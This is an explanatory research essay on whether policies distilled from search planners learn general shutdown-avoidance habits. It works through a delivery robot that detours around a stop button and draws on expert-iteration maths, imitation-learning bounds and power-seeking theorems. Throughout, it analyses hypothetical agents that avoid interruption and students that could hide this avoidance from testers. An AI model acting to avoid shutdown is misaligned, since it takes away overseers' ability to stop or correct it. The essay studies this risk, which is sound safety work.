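# Whether policies distilled from search learn general instrumental heuristics or only situation-specific moves

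## How a policy is trained to imitate search, and the question this raises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. The designers attach these rewards to events, such as plus one for winning a game or minus one for every step of delay, and training aims for the largest possible total. A policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. A planner instead simulates what would follow from the alternatives before each move, adds up the reward along the simulated paths, and picks the action whose paths score best. Planning produces strong choices but takes a lot of computation, whereas a trained policy gives an answer almost at once.

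In distillation, engineers run a search-based planner on many situations, record its choices, and train a network, called the student, to reproduce them. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat an earlier DeepMind program that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0 (DeepMind, 2017). According to Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, the success of AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, made combining tree search with deep networks a dominant approach for game-playing programs.

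The method matters for safety because a planner will act to avoid shutdown whenever shutdown lowers the reward in its simulations, even if nobody programmed it to avoid being turned off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that if shutdown yields a return of zero and continuing yields more, an agent scores higher by preventing the shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles for AI agents. Under this principle, human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. A student that copies a shutdown-avoiding planner will copy some of its evasions. It is much less clear whether the student also learns a broad habit of keeping options open and staying in operation,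 or only a set of responses tied to the situations in its training data.

People disagree about how much the answer matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the argument from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt the same means, such as self-preservation. The paper concludes that the argument needs substantial further assumptions to support the prediction that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult. The point about planners is narrower and survives this criticism, because anyone who knows the environment and the reward can calculate which actions earn the most reward.

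### A robot, a corridor and a stop button

Suppose a planner steers a delivery robot through an office building. The robot earns 50 points for handing over its parcel and loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The short route takes 8 steps and leads through a corridor with a stop button. In half of all runs, a passer-by presses the button, and the robot stands still until the run ends while continuing to lose a point per step. A detour of 12 steps avoids the corridor.

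The numbers come from a test environment built by Leike and colleagues, in which a warehouse robot must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it. The robot can disable the freezing by first stepping on a button, but this lengthens its path. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment and reports returns of 42 for an uninterrupted run on the short path and 38 for the path via the button. The delivery robot goes round the hazard instead of disabling it, but the arithmetic is the same.

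Let p be the chance that someone presses the button. The expected value of the corridor is (1 − p) × 42 + p × (−100), or 42 − 142p. At p = 0.5 that is −29, against 38 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour, as it would for any p above about 2.8%. This threshold depends on what happens after a press. If a press ended the run at once with a total of zero, the detour would be better only above about 9.5%. If a colleague finished the delivery and the robot got full credit, the detour would never be better. The planner redoes this calculation in every state, using the probabilities and penalties in its model of the building, and the student gets a list of states with a recommended move for each.

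### Expert iteration

The training loop that produces such students is called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed a version for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In both versions, the search serves as the expert and the network as the apprentice, and each round of the loop improves them both.

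A round begins with the network guiding a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. For every action a in a state s, AlphaGo Zero's search stores the number of visits so far N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the simulations that passed that way, and a prior probability P(s,a) supplied by the network. Each simulation descends the tree by taking the action with the highest

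Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have turned out well. The second favours actions that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. On reaching a new state at the edge of the tree, the search asks the network for an evaluation and passes the result back up the path. (The Hex program at first used random play to the end of the game in place of this evaluation.)

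In the office building, an untrained network might put a prior of 0.6 on the corridor because it is short. The first simulations take the corridor, but about half of them return heavy losses, which lowers its average value. Simulations of the detour return 38, so the search favors the detour. After 1,600 simulations, the detour might have 1,552 visits and the corridor 48.

These visit counts now become the training target:

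π_search(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharp the target is. With τ = 1 the junction yields 0.97 for the detour and 0.03 for the corridor. With τ = 0.5 the detour gets 0.999, and as τ approaches zero it gets everything. The network, whose own probabilities are π_θ(a|s) with θ standing for its adjustable weights, then trains to minimise the loss

L = −Σ_a π_search(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

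averaged over the recorded states. A network that gives both routes 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at the junction. One that matches the search exactly has a loss of 0.13, the lowest value possible for this target. The updated network then supplies the priors for the next search, which starts with a strong lean towards the detour and can spend its simulations on other matters. Then the round repeats. AlphaGo Zero's first run went through 4.9 million games of self-play in this way, with 1,600 simulations for every move.

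The full probabilities, known as soft targets, carry more information than the chosen move alone. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on chosen moves and another on soft targets, which were each move's share of the search's visits. The networks failed to predict the search's favourite move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions respectively, but the one trained on soft targets was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. The researchers attribute this to soft targets penalising a mistake less when two moves are nearly equal, which lets the network focus its accuracy on more important decisions.

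Even so, the soft target is a thin summary of the search. The 67 points that separate the two routes appear nowhere in the loss, and neither do the simulated paths or the reason the corridor scored badly. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, note that the search's value estimates influence the visit counts only implicitly, by guiding where the simulations go. They also prove something about what the target consists of. The visit distribution approximates the distribution y that maximises

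Σ_a Q(s,a) y(a) − λ · KL(π_θ, y)

where KL measures how far y departs from the network's existing policy and λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. So the student learns from a compromise between fresh calculation and its own earlier habits, and with a small search budget the habits weigh more.

"The student receives only recommended moves" is exact for a network that learns only a policy, as the first Hex networks did, but it is a simplification for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's loss has a further term, (z − v)², which trains a second output v of the same network to predict the winner z. A delivery robot trained this way would also learn that runs through the corridor tend to end badly, and it would store this knowledge in the same weights that produce its moves. Silver and colleagues found that combining the two tasks in one network raised playing strength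 by around 600 Elo, which they attribute mainly to a common representation that serves several uses.

The two programs also differ in how they generate training states. In the Hex loop the apprentice plays the games and the search labels the positions it reaches, whereas in AlphaGo Zero the search itself plays. This matters for the robot because a planner that always takes the detour generates no data from inside the corridor, while a clumsy apprentice sometimes enters it and gets a label there. Boige and colleagues, writing about a related method that trains on one-step lookahead, warn that a narrow distribution of training states may miss strategically important ones. Shutdown situations are likely to be among the rare states that such a distribution could miss.

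### Four things the student could learn

A student network can reach a low loss on the recorded states by learning quite different things. It might have memorised specific responses, such as turning left at a particular junction in a particular floor plan. It might have learned local rules, such as "turn away from corridors with a red box on the wall", which apply in many places but depend on a particular cue. It might have acquired a general instrumental heuristic, a learned tendency to avoid whatever would halt it. Or it might run its own search, predicting the outcomes of its options and choosing by how well they serve a goal.

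A policy could plan without explicit search code. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They argue that a single network could do this by representing outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They call it an open question how far existing networks do this, and evidence from chess and Go networks bears directly on it.

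In the original building, all four students take the detour. To tell them apart, the owners could replace the stop button with something unfamiliar, such as a radio cut-off that halts robots in the atrium in half of all runs, with a notice at the atrium door that the robot's camera can read. The 8-step route now passes through the atrium, and a 12-step detour avoids it. In a further variant, the detour takes 90 steps. It is then worth −40, compared with −29 for risking the atrium, so the original planner would go through the atrium.

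| What the student learned | Old button, new corridor | Radio cut-off, 12-step detour | Radio cut-off, 90-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised responses | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |
| Local rules about the button | Detour | Atrium | Atrium |
| General instrumental heuristic | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Own search, aimed at delivery | Detour | Detour | Atrium |

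The 90-step column matters because a heuristic and a search behave differently only once avoiding shutdown has stopped being useful. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Langosco and others, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent still competently collected keys it had no use for. Ngo and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, and distinguish it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy acts incompetently. A robot that walks 90 steps to stay switched on shows goal misgeneralisation, whereas one that hesitates at the atrium door because nothing there resembles its training data shows capability misgeneralisation.

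The test has three weaknesses. First, a student whose training never connected notices with halted robots cannot react to the notice, whatever it has learned about stop buttons, so walking through the atrium is evidence for local rules only if the student can recognise the cut-off. Second, a strong enough habit of saving time would override the heuristic and send the robot into the atrium, making it look like a planner. Third, an internal search whose goal had become staying in operation would match the heuristic in every column. Telling those two apart would require a building where staying in operation takes an unfamiliar sequence of several moves, which a search could find but a heuristic is unlikely to produce.

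### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a pair of terms for the difference between the planner and its student. Direct optimisation computes the best response on the spot, for the situation at hand; planning and Monte Carlo tree search are the standard cases. Amortised optimisation spends the effort beforehand. It gathers a dataset of situations with their solutions and fits a function that maps one to the other, after which each new answer costs a single pass through the network. In the notation used above, the planner solves

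a = argmax_a Q(s,a)

afresh in every state s, whereas the student's weights solve

θ = argmin_θ Σ_s L(s; θ)

once, over the recorded states, and then stay fixed. The loss of expert iteration is an amortised objective whose solutions come from a direct optimiser.

Millidge argues that, given enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave arbitrarily differently from how it did before, because a deeper search may find a plan that no earlier search reached. Outside its training data, an amortised policy can act only as its network generalises, and he expects the resulting behaviour to stay mostly close to previous behaviour. He therefore thinks most of the danger comes from systems with a directly maximising component, rather than from scaled-up generative models that only fit a distribution. He also expects AI to move towards such systems, in the form of hybrids in which learned habits guide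 a search.

Applied to the robot, Millidge's view favours memorised responses and local rules over the two broader outcomes, and it makes the planner the main concern. The view assumes that the training data contain little unsafe behaviour and that a network trained in the amortised way does no direct optimisation inside. Both assumptions are less secure when the network is trained to imitate search. A planner's records include its evasions wherever shutdown would have reduced its reward, and a student that fits those records well will reproduce the evasions without any calculation. Millidge also thinks a fixed-length forward pass makes a powerful internal search hard to build, which is a reasonable expectation but does not rule out the fourth outcome.

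In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) describes the network as trained to bypass a computationally intensive search and to match a target that changes as the search improves. He proposes the same loop as a model for building aligned systems, provided that the step that improves the policy also preserves its alignment. He shares the worry about the planner, saying that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

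AlexMennen (2018) argues in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that the usual measure of a Go program, games won, hides two separate properties, capability and alignment. A program could be aligned but weak, best described as trying to win yet losing to moderate players. It could also be capable but misaligned, skilfully steering games towards board positions that some faulty evaluation rates highly. In this account, the search phase increases both properties because it plays better and corrects mistaken evaluations along the way. Retraining the network should decrease both, because the network only approximates the search. This loss is smaller than the gain from search, so the loop still makes progress.

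The capability half of this claim has been measured, with mixed results. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without search, while the full program rated 5,185. A gap of only 200 points means that the stronger side wins three games in four. But the best Hex network that Anthony and colleagues trained on plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so a network can lose almost no strength when the teacher is weaker and there is plenty of data. The alignment half has no comparable measurement, and win rates cannot provide one, for the reason AlexMennen gives.

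His remark also leaves open how a loss of alignment would change the robot's behavior. He uses "alignment" to mean fidelity to the game's objective, and in the office building the planner dodges the button because doing so serves its objective. A student that has lost some of that fidelity might enter the corridor, which would make it worse at deliveries but easier to stop. It might equally keep dodging the button but no longer distinguish when doing so is worth the extra steps.

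The two losses do not have to come in a fixed proportion. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests choosing the recorded trajectories so that the student learns the teacher's important capabilities but not its problematic propensities, for instance by distilling skills learned through reinforcement learning back into the original pretrained model. For the delivery robot, engineers would train on ordinary deliveries and drop the runs in which the planner went round the corridor to avoid the button. Whether that removes the propensity depends on which of the four things the student learns. Dropping those runs would remove a local rule about the button, but the student might also learn a general habit of staying in operation from runs with no button, such as those in which the planner avoided stairwells and flat batteries.

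## How rarely shutdown situations appear in distillation data

A shutdown situation here means a state in which someone can switch the robot off and the robot can still act to prevent it. In the office building, this happens when a passer-by reaches for the stop button and the robot has time to back away. A planner with foresight seldom lets such a confrontation develop, so engineers who search its records for shutdown evasion may find very few open cases. A student learns little about situations that almost never occur in its data.

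### A million recorded states

Suppose the engineers record a million states from the planner's deliveries. If one state in 100,000 is a shutdown situation, the record will contain about 10 of them. If the frequency is one in 1,000,000, the expected number is 1, and the chance that the record contains none at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

or 37%. To have a 95% chance of even one example at this frequency, the engineers would need about three million states.

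These figures treat the states as independent draws, which overstates how much information the record contains. If a confrontation lasts five steps, ten shutdown states amount to about two confrontations, and the chance that the record contains none rises from 0.005% to about 14%.

Such states also have almost no weight in the training loss. Say the planner always backs away from the reaching hand, while the student gives backing away and standing still a probability of 0.5 each. The student's loss at that state is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones), whereas a perfect copy would have a loss of zero. But training minimises the average over all recorded states. With shutdown situations at a frequency p of one in 100,000, the student's indecision adds only

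p · ln 2 = 0.00001 × 0.69 ≈ 0.000007 nats

At the junction, the search gave the detour a probability of 0.97. The detour is 12 steps long, so about one recorded state in 12 is a junction. Giving the detour 0.972 instead of 0.970 would raise a student's average loss by roughly as much as tossing a coin in every confrontation.

More generally, if the student's average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by ε, and shutdown situations make up a fraction p of the data, its excess loss in those situations can be as high as ε/p. If ε is a thousandth of a nat and p is one in 100,000, that limit is 100 nats, enough for the student to give the planner's action almost no probability. Engineers therefore can't infer from a low average loss how well the student matches the planner in shutdown situations.

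The student may still get rare shutdown situations right. A large network may well memorise ten distinctive examples, and a confident mistake on any of them produces a large loss for that example. Giving the planner's action a probability of 1%, for instance, produces a loss of 4.6 nats. But many different rules fit ten examples. If the data contains no shutdown examples, the student's response to shutdown comes entirely from what it learned in other states.

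Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, base a proof on the same weakness. It concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's behaviour. Distilling a planner is one case. They imagine an environment with two states, one common and one rare, where each run starts in one state and stays there. Two possible experts act identically in the common state and differently in the rare one, which is the only state that gives reward. Until a run starts in the rare state, the learner cannot tell which expert it is copying. If the chance of such a start is about 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the learner will often finish training without having seen one. The researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected shortfall smaller than a constant times H/n, where H is the number of steps in a run. Letting the learner question the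 expert during training doesn't help, because both experts give the same answers about the common state.

The researchers then add a state that reveals which expert is which. The expert never goes there, so recordings of its behaviour don't help identify it, but a learner that deliberately visits the state can identify the expert within a handful of runs. In the office building, the equivalent would be to stage confrontations and record what the planner does.

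### Steering away early

If nobody stages confrontations, how often they occur depends on how the planner chooses its moves. A million states make about 83,000 runs of 12 steps. If the planner chose moves in proportion to the search's visit counts, it would enter the corridor in 3% of runs, or about 2,500, and a passer-by would press the button in half of those. At the sharper temperature of 0.5, it would enter about 80 times, and the button would be pressed in about 40 of those runs. If it always took the most visited move, it would never enter the corridor.

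AlphaZero's usual practice is close to the last case. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) says that the program samples moves from the visit counts only for the first few moves of a game, then plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search, so some simulations try moves that would otherwise be neglected. A corridor that scores 67 points worse than the detour is still unlikely to receive the most visits.

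In a real building, someone may install a new button or walk up to the robot in the lobby to switch it off. Confrontations would then occur at a low rate, and a planner with a better model of the building and its people would have fewer of them. So the planners best at avoiding shutdown may produce the fewest examples of openly resisting it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) provides the closest experimental parallel. It describes a student trained to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planner that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The student used features of the game image to choose which of four buttons to press. When trained only on the planner's play, the student did not improve with more data. A main reason was that Mario often got stuck against an obstacle.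 The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

The planner's early steering left a gap in the data here, and the gap remained however much the planner played. The students were simple linear classifiers, and a modern network might have worked out how to jump from a standing start. The missing behaviour was also a skill that the game rewards. A student that ends up at a stop button without having seen the planner there could freeze or carry on as if nothing were happening, and either response would make the student easier to stop.

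### States that exist only in the search tree

The planner simulates confrontations, but none of these simulations appear in the student's training data. In the running example, 48 of the 1,600 simulations at each junction enter the corridor. Over 83,000 runs, this comes to about four million simulated entries, half of which end with a press of the button.

Trudeau and Bowling explain that AlphaZero stores training targets only for states that actually occur in a game, each of which is the root of a search tree. A state reached only deeper in the tree influences the visit counts at the root but gets no training target of its own.

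This part of the rarity comes from a design choice that engineers have had reason to change. Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of interesting states and starts many of its practice games from them instead of from the opening position. In one version, the archive contains every non-terminal state that the search examined during complete games. Any of these states can start a new game, and so become the root of a search with its own training target. The same method would start the robot inside the corridor, with a hand already moving toward the button, and record what the planner recommends. Trudeau and Bowling report that Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

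Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found less benefit in picking restart states at random. They compared AlphaZero with a version of Go-Exploit that archives only states from played games, and with their method, which restarts from states of high regret. The regret of a state is the average squared difference between the program's evaluations from that point on and the final result. Most states have almost no regret, so they trained a network to rank states by regret and applied it to both the played positions and those inside the search tree. On average across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, their method was 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit, so Go-Exploit was slightly weaker than AlphaZero.

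The two approaches would include shutdown situations at different rates. Random restarts from the tree would include the corridor about as often as the search visits it. Restarts by regret favour states whose outcomes the program predicts poorly. In a game without chance events, a confrontation whose outcome the planner already predicts correctly has low regret and would rarely be selected. Engineers who adopt restarts by regret, the stronger method, to save computation might therefore add few confrontations to the record, unless the planner predicts their outcomes poorly.

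### What the early detours teach

A good objection to this is that the planner's avoidance of shutdown is rare in the record only if one looks for it at the button. The planner avoids shutdown at the junction on every run, and the student receives about 83,000 examples of it.

A student that gave both routes a probability of 0.5 at the junction would exceed the lowest possible loss there by 0.56 nats, or about 0.047 nats averaged over all recorded states. That average is nearly 7,000 times the excess loss from the same indecision in confrontations, if confrontations make up one in 100,000 states. The student will learn the detour even if it never sees anyone reach for the button. If the planner also keeps its battery well charged and avoids lifts that often break down, its choices in thousands of ordinary states will slightly favour staying in operation. The data may cover such a widespread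 habit well even if they contain very few examples of open resistance.

This is an inference from how the data arise, and no experiment described so far tests it. It also depends on the examples being varied as well as numerous. All 83,000 junction records come from the same junction, so "turn left here" fits them as well as any broader rule. The case for a general habit would be stronger if, for instance, the records came from a hundred buildings where robots get halted in many different ways, because memorising each hazard would then be harder than learning what the hazards have in common. Even so, the records would include corridors that the planner did enter because the chance of a press was below 2.8%. To fit those too, a student would have to learn something about when the detour is worth the steps, which is closer to the planner's own calculation than to a blanket habit.

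If the inference is right, the student would be hard to test. It would tend to avoid places where people can stop it, but would have no particular response once somebody reached for the shutdown button. An engineer who pressed the button would see the robot comply and could easily miss the avoidance.

### How mistakes lead into unfamiliar states

A student does not have to wait for a stranger with a new button to end up outside its data, because its own mistakes can take it there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard analysis. Suppose a student deviates from the expert at a fraction ε of steps when someone tests it on states from the expert's own runs. Let a run last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The student's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

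T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any step, and another because that mistake can put the student in a state it wasn't trained on, where it may get every remaining step wrong. With T = 100 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10. It would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred.

The bound is a worst case, but the growth it describes can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. The model is always given the correct previous item in training, but is given its own prediction in use. For the same error rate of one in a thousand, his formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps.

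Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. First the expert acts, and the student trains on the recordings. Then the student acts while the expert labels every state it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken. The new examples join the old ones, the student trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. The student's excess cost is then at most about

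uTε

where ε is now the error rate on states that the students themselves reach and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can usually repair the damage in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T.

In the Mario game, students trained with DAgger learned to free themselves because they kept getting stuck during training and the planner kept supplying the action to take. The best student covered an average distance of about 3,030 in stages around 4,200 to 4,300 long. The researchers also trained a student to steer a kart around a floating track, using recordings of a human driver. Extra laps by the human did not help, since they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

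When the hazard is a stop button, even a perfect planner cannot undo a press, so u can be as large as T and the guaranteed bound again grows with T². Like the Hex loop, DAgger collects labels wherever an error-prone student goes, including inside the corridor. Engineers who use it to make deliveries more reliable would therefore also collect labels that show the student how to avoid having the button pressed.

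Foster and colleagues revise this picture considerably. They show that plain imitation from recordings, with no questions to the expert, can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, the kind used in expert iteration. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the student's shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the run does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, as it does under DAgger in favourable cases.

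The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The student and the expert go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The student therefore cannot have a tendency to go wrong that appears only when it is acting. In a run where they disagree, the student loses at most R. Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that the student's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps.

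The result depends on conditions that a distilled planner may not meet. The student must share its parameters across all steps of a run, as ordinary networks do, and it must be able to represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured the second condition in their experiments by giving the student and the expert the same architecture. But a network that answers in one pass may be unable to reproduce a search with 1,600 simulations, and AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without its search. When the student can only approximate the expert, growth with the length of the run can return, depending on how one measures the approximation error. An expert that picks its moves at random from a distribution, as AlphaZero does early in a game, is also harder to copy, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the run's length.

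Even under the best conditions, the guarantee covers only reward. If one run in 10,000 contains a confrontation, the student's behavior there can lower its average reward by at most a ten-thousandth of R. The revised theory makes the student less likely to reach unfamiliar states through its own small errors, so confrontations are about as rare in use as they were in training, but it doesn't establish what the student will do when one occurs.

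### Whether an imitator can go beyond its data

How a distilled policy behaves in these rare situations depends on how well imitation-trained models generalise, and people who work on AI alignment disagree about this. In one online dispute, a participant named Cole defended a plan to build safe AI systems purely by imitating humans. He conceded that present imitation is not faithful enough and generalises poorly to situations unlike the training data. But he saw no reason why imitation should generalise worse than other methods, and suspected that his critic had too narrow a dataset in mind. He added that models which never learn to generalise in this way would be much less dangerous.

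The critic thought the limit was deep and proposed a test. Researchers would train AlphaZero at chess to a rating of 2,500, keeping snapshots of every stage. They would then train a general-purpose network on the whole history, freeze its weights, and see whether it could continue the trend until it played at 3,500. Both sides accepted that copying a single snapshot is easy. The critic was sure that nobody could copy the process of improvement, because it consists of search, self-play and weight updates over millions of games. Cole agreed that present methods could not do this, but he thought future imitation learners could if they had access to the same simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

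The writer gwern argued more specifically that the critic overrated the difficulty of putting search into a network. A tree search is an algorithm like any other, so a language model can write it out as a sequence. A Go position with value estimates takes a few hundred tokens, so a context of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 positions. This is enough to consider 14 moves with 14 replies to each, correct the estimates and move on to the next position. The critic did not object to the design. But gwern's version also updates the model's weights as it runs, and the critic had argued that some such system would be necessary and would no longer be pure imitation.

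None of the three offered an experiment, and the chess test requires much more of a student than the shutdown question does. Going from 2,500 to 3,500 means discovering strategies that appear nowhere in the data, whereas a robot that has learned to stay away from stop buttons only has to recognise that a radio cut-off is similar. The critic could therefore be entirely right about chess and the robot's habit could still carry over. The exchange bears more directly on whether a student might run a search of its own. If gwern is right that networks can learn to search fairly easily, a student could work out how to evade a confrontation that no record contains, and engineers could predict very little about its behaviour from the number of shutdown examples in its data.

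## What the power-seeking theorems say about learned policies

When the records contain no confrontations, engineers cannot look up what a student will do in one. They can still get a prediction from a small group of theorems that work by counting goals. An agent that keeps running can still reach many different outcomes, and shutdown rules them all out. Staying on therefore serves most of the goals an agent might have, so someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal should expect it to avoid shutdown.

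In this work, "power-seeking" means moving towards states from which an agent could, on average, do well on a wide range of reward functions. It can include actions as ordinary as leaving the first room of a video game.

Turner and four colleagues proved an early version of the power-seeking theorems in 2021 for agents that always act optimally, which trained networks seldom do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker requirement, roughly that changing an agent's goal can change what it chooses.

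### Counting by rearrangement

Their example is a fork in the game Pac-Man. On the left, a ghost kills Pac-Man at once. On the right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utility function assigns 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. An agent that maximises this utility goes left and dies. But the same three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and the agent goes left in only two of them.

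| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

These six rearrangements form the orbit of the original utility function. In general, θ is the parameter that sets the agent's target, and its orbit is the set of all permutations of its entries. (Here θ is a list of utilities or rewards, not a network's weights as in the first section.) Let f(A|θ) be the probability that the agent ends up in the set of outcomes A, and f(B|θ) the probability that it ends up in the set B. In this example, A contains only the ghost and B contains the two fruits.

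The function f is multiply retargetable from A to B, with multiplicity n, if for each orbit there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. They apply to every θ in the orbit that makes A more likely than B:

1. Each permutation reverses the choice, so that f(B|φᵢ·θ) > f(A|φᵢ·θ).
2. Each rearranged parameter φᵢ·θ still belongs to the set Θ of parameters under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit.

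Every parameter that favours A then brings along n partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner. The theorem follows by counting. In every orbit,

(number of θ' with f(B|θ') > f(A|θ')) ≥ n × (number of θ' with f(A|θ') > f(B|θ'))

For Pac-Man, n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's. B is therefore at least as likely as A for at least n/(n+1), or two thirds, of the parameters in each orbit.

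The result holds for each orbit separately, so the theorem can cover "most" parameters without a probability distribution over goals. But going from "most rearrangements" to "probably" requires an argument that the process which gives an agent its goal does not favour some rearrangements over others.

### Agents that choose badly

None of the three conditions requires the agent to choose well. An agent that minimises utility walks into the ghost only when the ghost has the lowest number, which again happens in two of the six arrangements. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks outcomes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their utility. At a temperature of 1, its probability of dying is 0.993 in the two arrangements where the ghost has 10, and at most 0.007 in the other four.

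A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives when the ghost has 0, because only the fruits exceed the threshold. In the other four arrangements, the ghost and one fruit exceed it, so the satisficer survives half the time. It is therefore never more likely to choose the ghost than to survive, but the two are equally likely in most of its orbit. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and for one that picks at random from the top fraction of its options. They extend the result to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. All these rules treat outcomes symmetrically, so relabeling the outcomes changes the choices in the same way.

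An agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its utilities is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. This rule, called "stubborn" in the paper, is a fair model of a distilled student in some situations.

For these choice rules, B counts as the larger set only if it contains n copies of A, where a copy is A with its outcomes relabelled. If the outcomes are guaranteed, this means B has n times as many of them. With gambles, having more outcomes may not be enough, as in the office building. The corridor is an even gamble between being stopped and delivering early, while the detour always delivers late. Relabelling can't turn a gamble into a sure thing or the reverse, so neither route contains a copy of the other.

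Whether most reward assignments favour the detour then depends on the size of the middle reward. The rewards 10, m and 0, with m between 0 and 10, can be assigned to the three outcomes (stopped, delivered early, delivered late) in six ways. A maximiser prefers the detour in four of the six if m is 6, but the corridor in four of the six if m is 4. The delivery robot's planner takes the detour because of its actual rewards and the actual chance of a press, and this could not have been predicted from a general tendency among goals.

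### What the theorem claims for reinforcement learning

For a trained agent, the decision-maker in the theorem is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy that then acts. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to the process and power-seeking to the policy it produces.

Their test case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with deadly traps, many rooms and few rewards. Consider first an exhaustive planner that maximises the reward of whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more different screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since the agent can then show more rooms, more items and more scores. The planner is retargetable from staying to leaving with

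n = |screens that require leaving| / |screens that require staying|

rounded down. This is a very large number, so for nearly all rearrangements of the rewards, the planner leaves.

Learning algorithms don't search exhaustively, and the argument about them is less formal. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end, with one value each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward. Swapping the values therefore can't send it elsewhere, so it is not retargetable. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword there. If it learns to stay in the first room because the key has the higher value, swapping the values of the key and sword makes it leave. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm built for exploration, should be even more retargetable.

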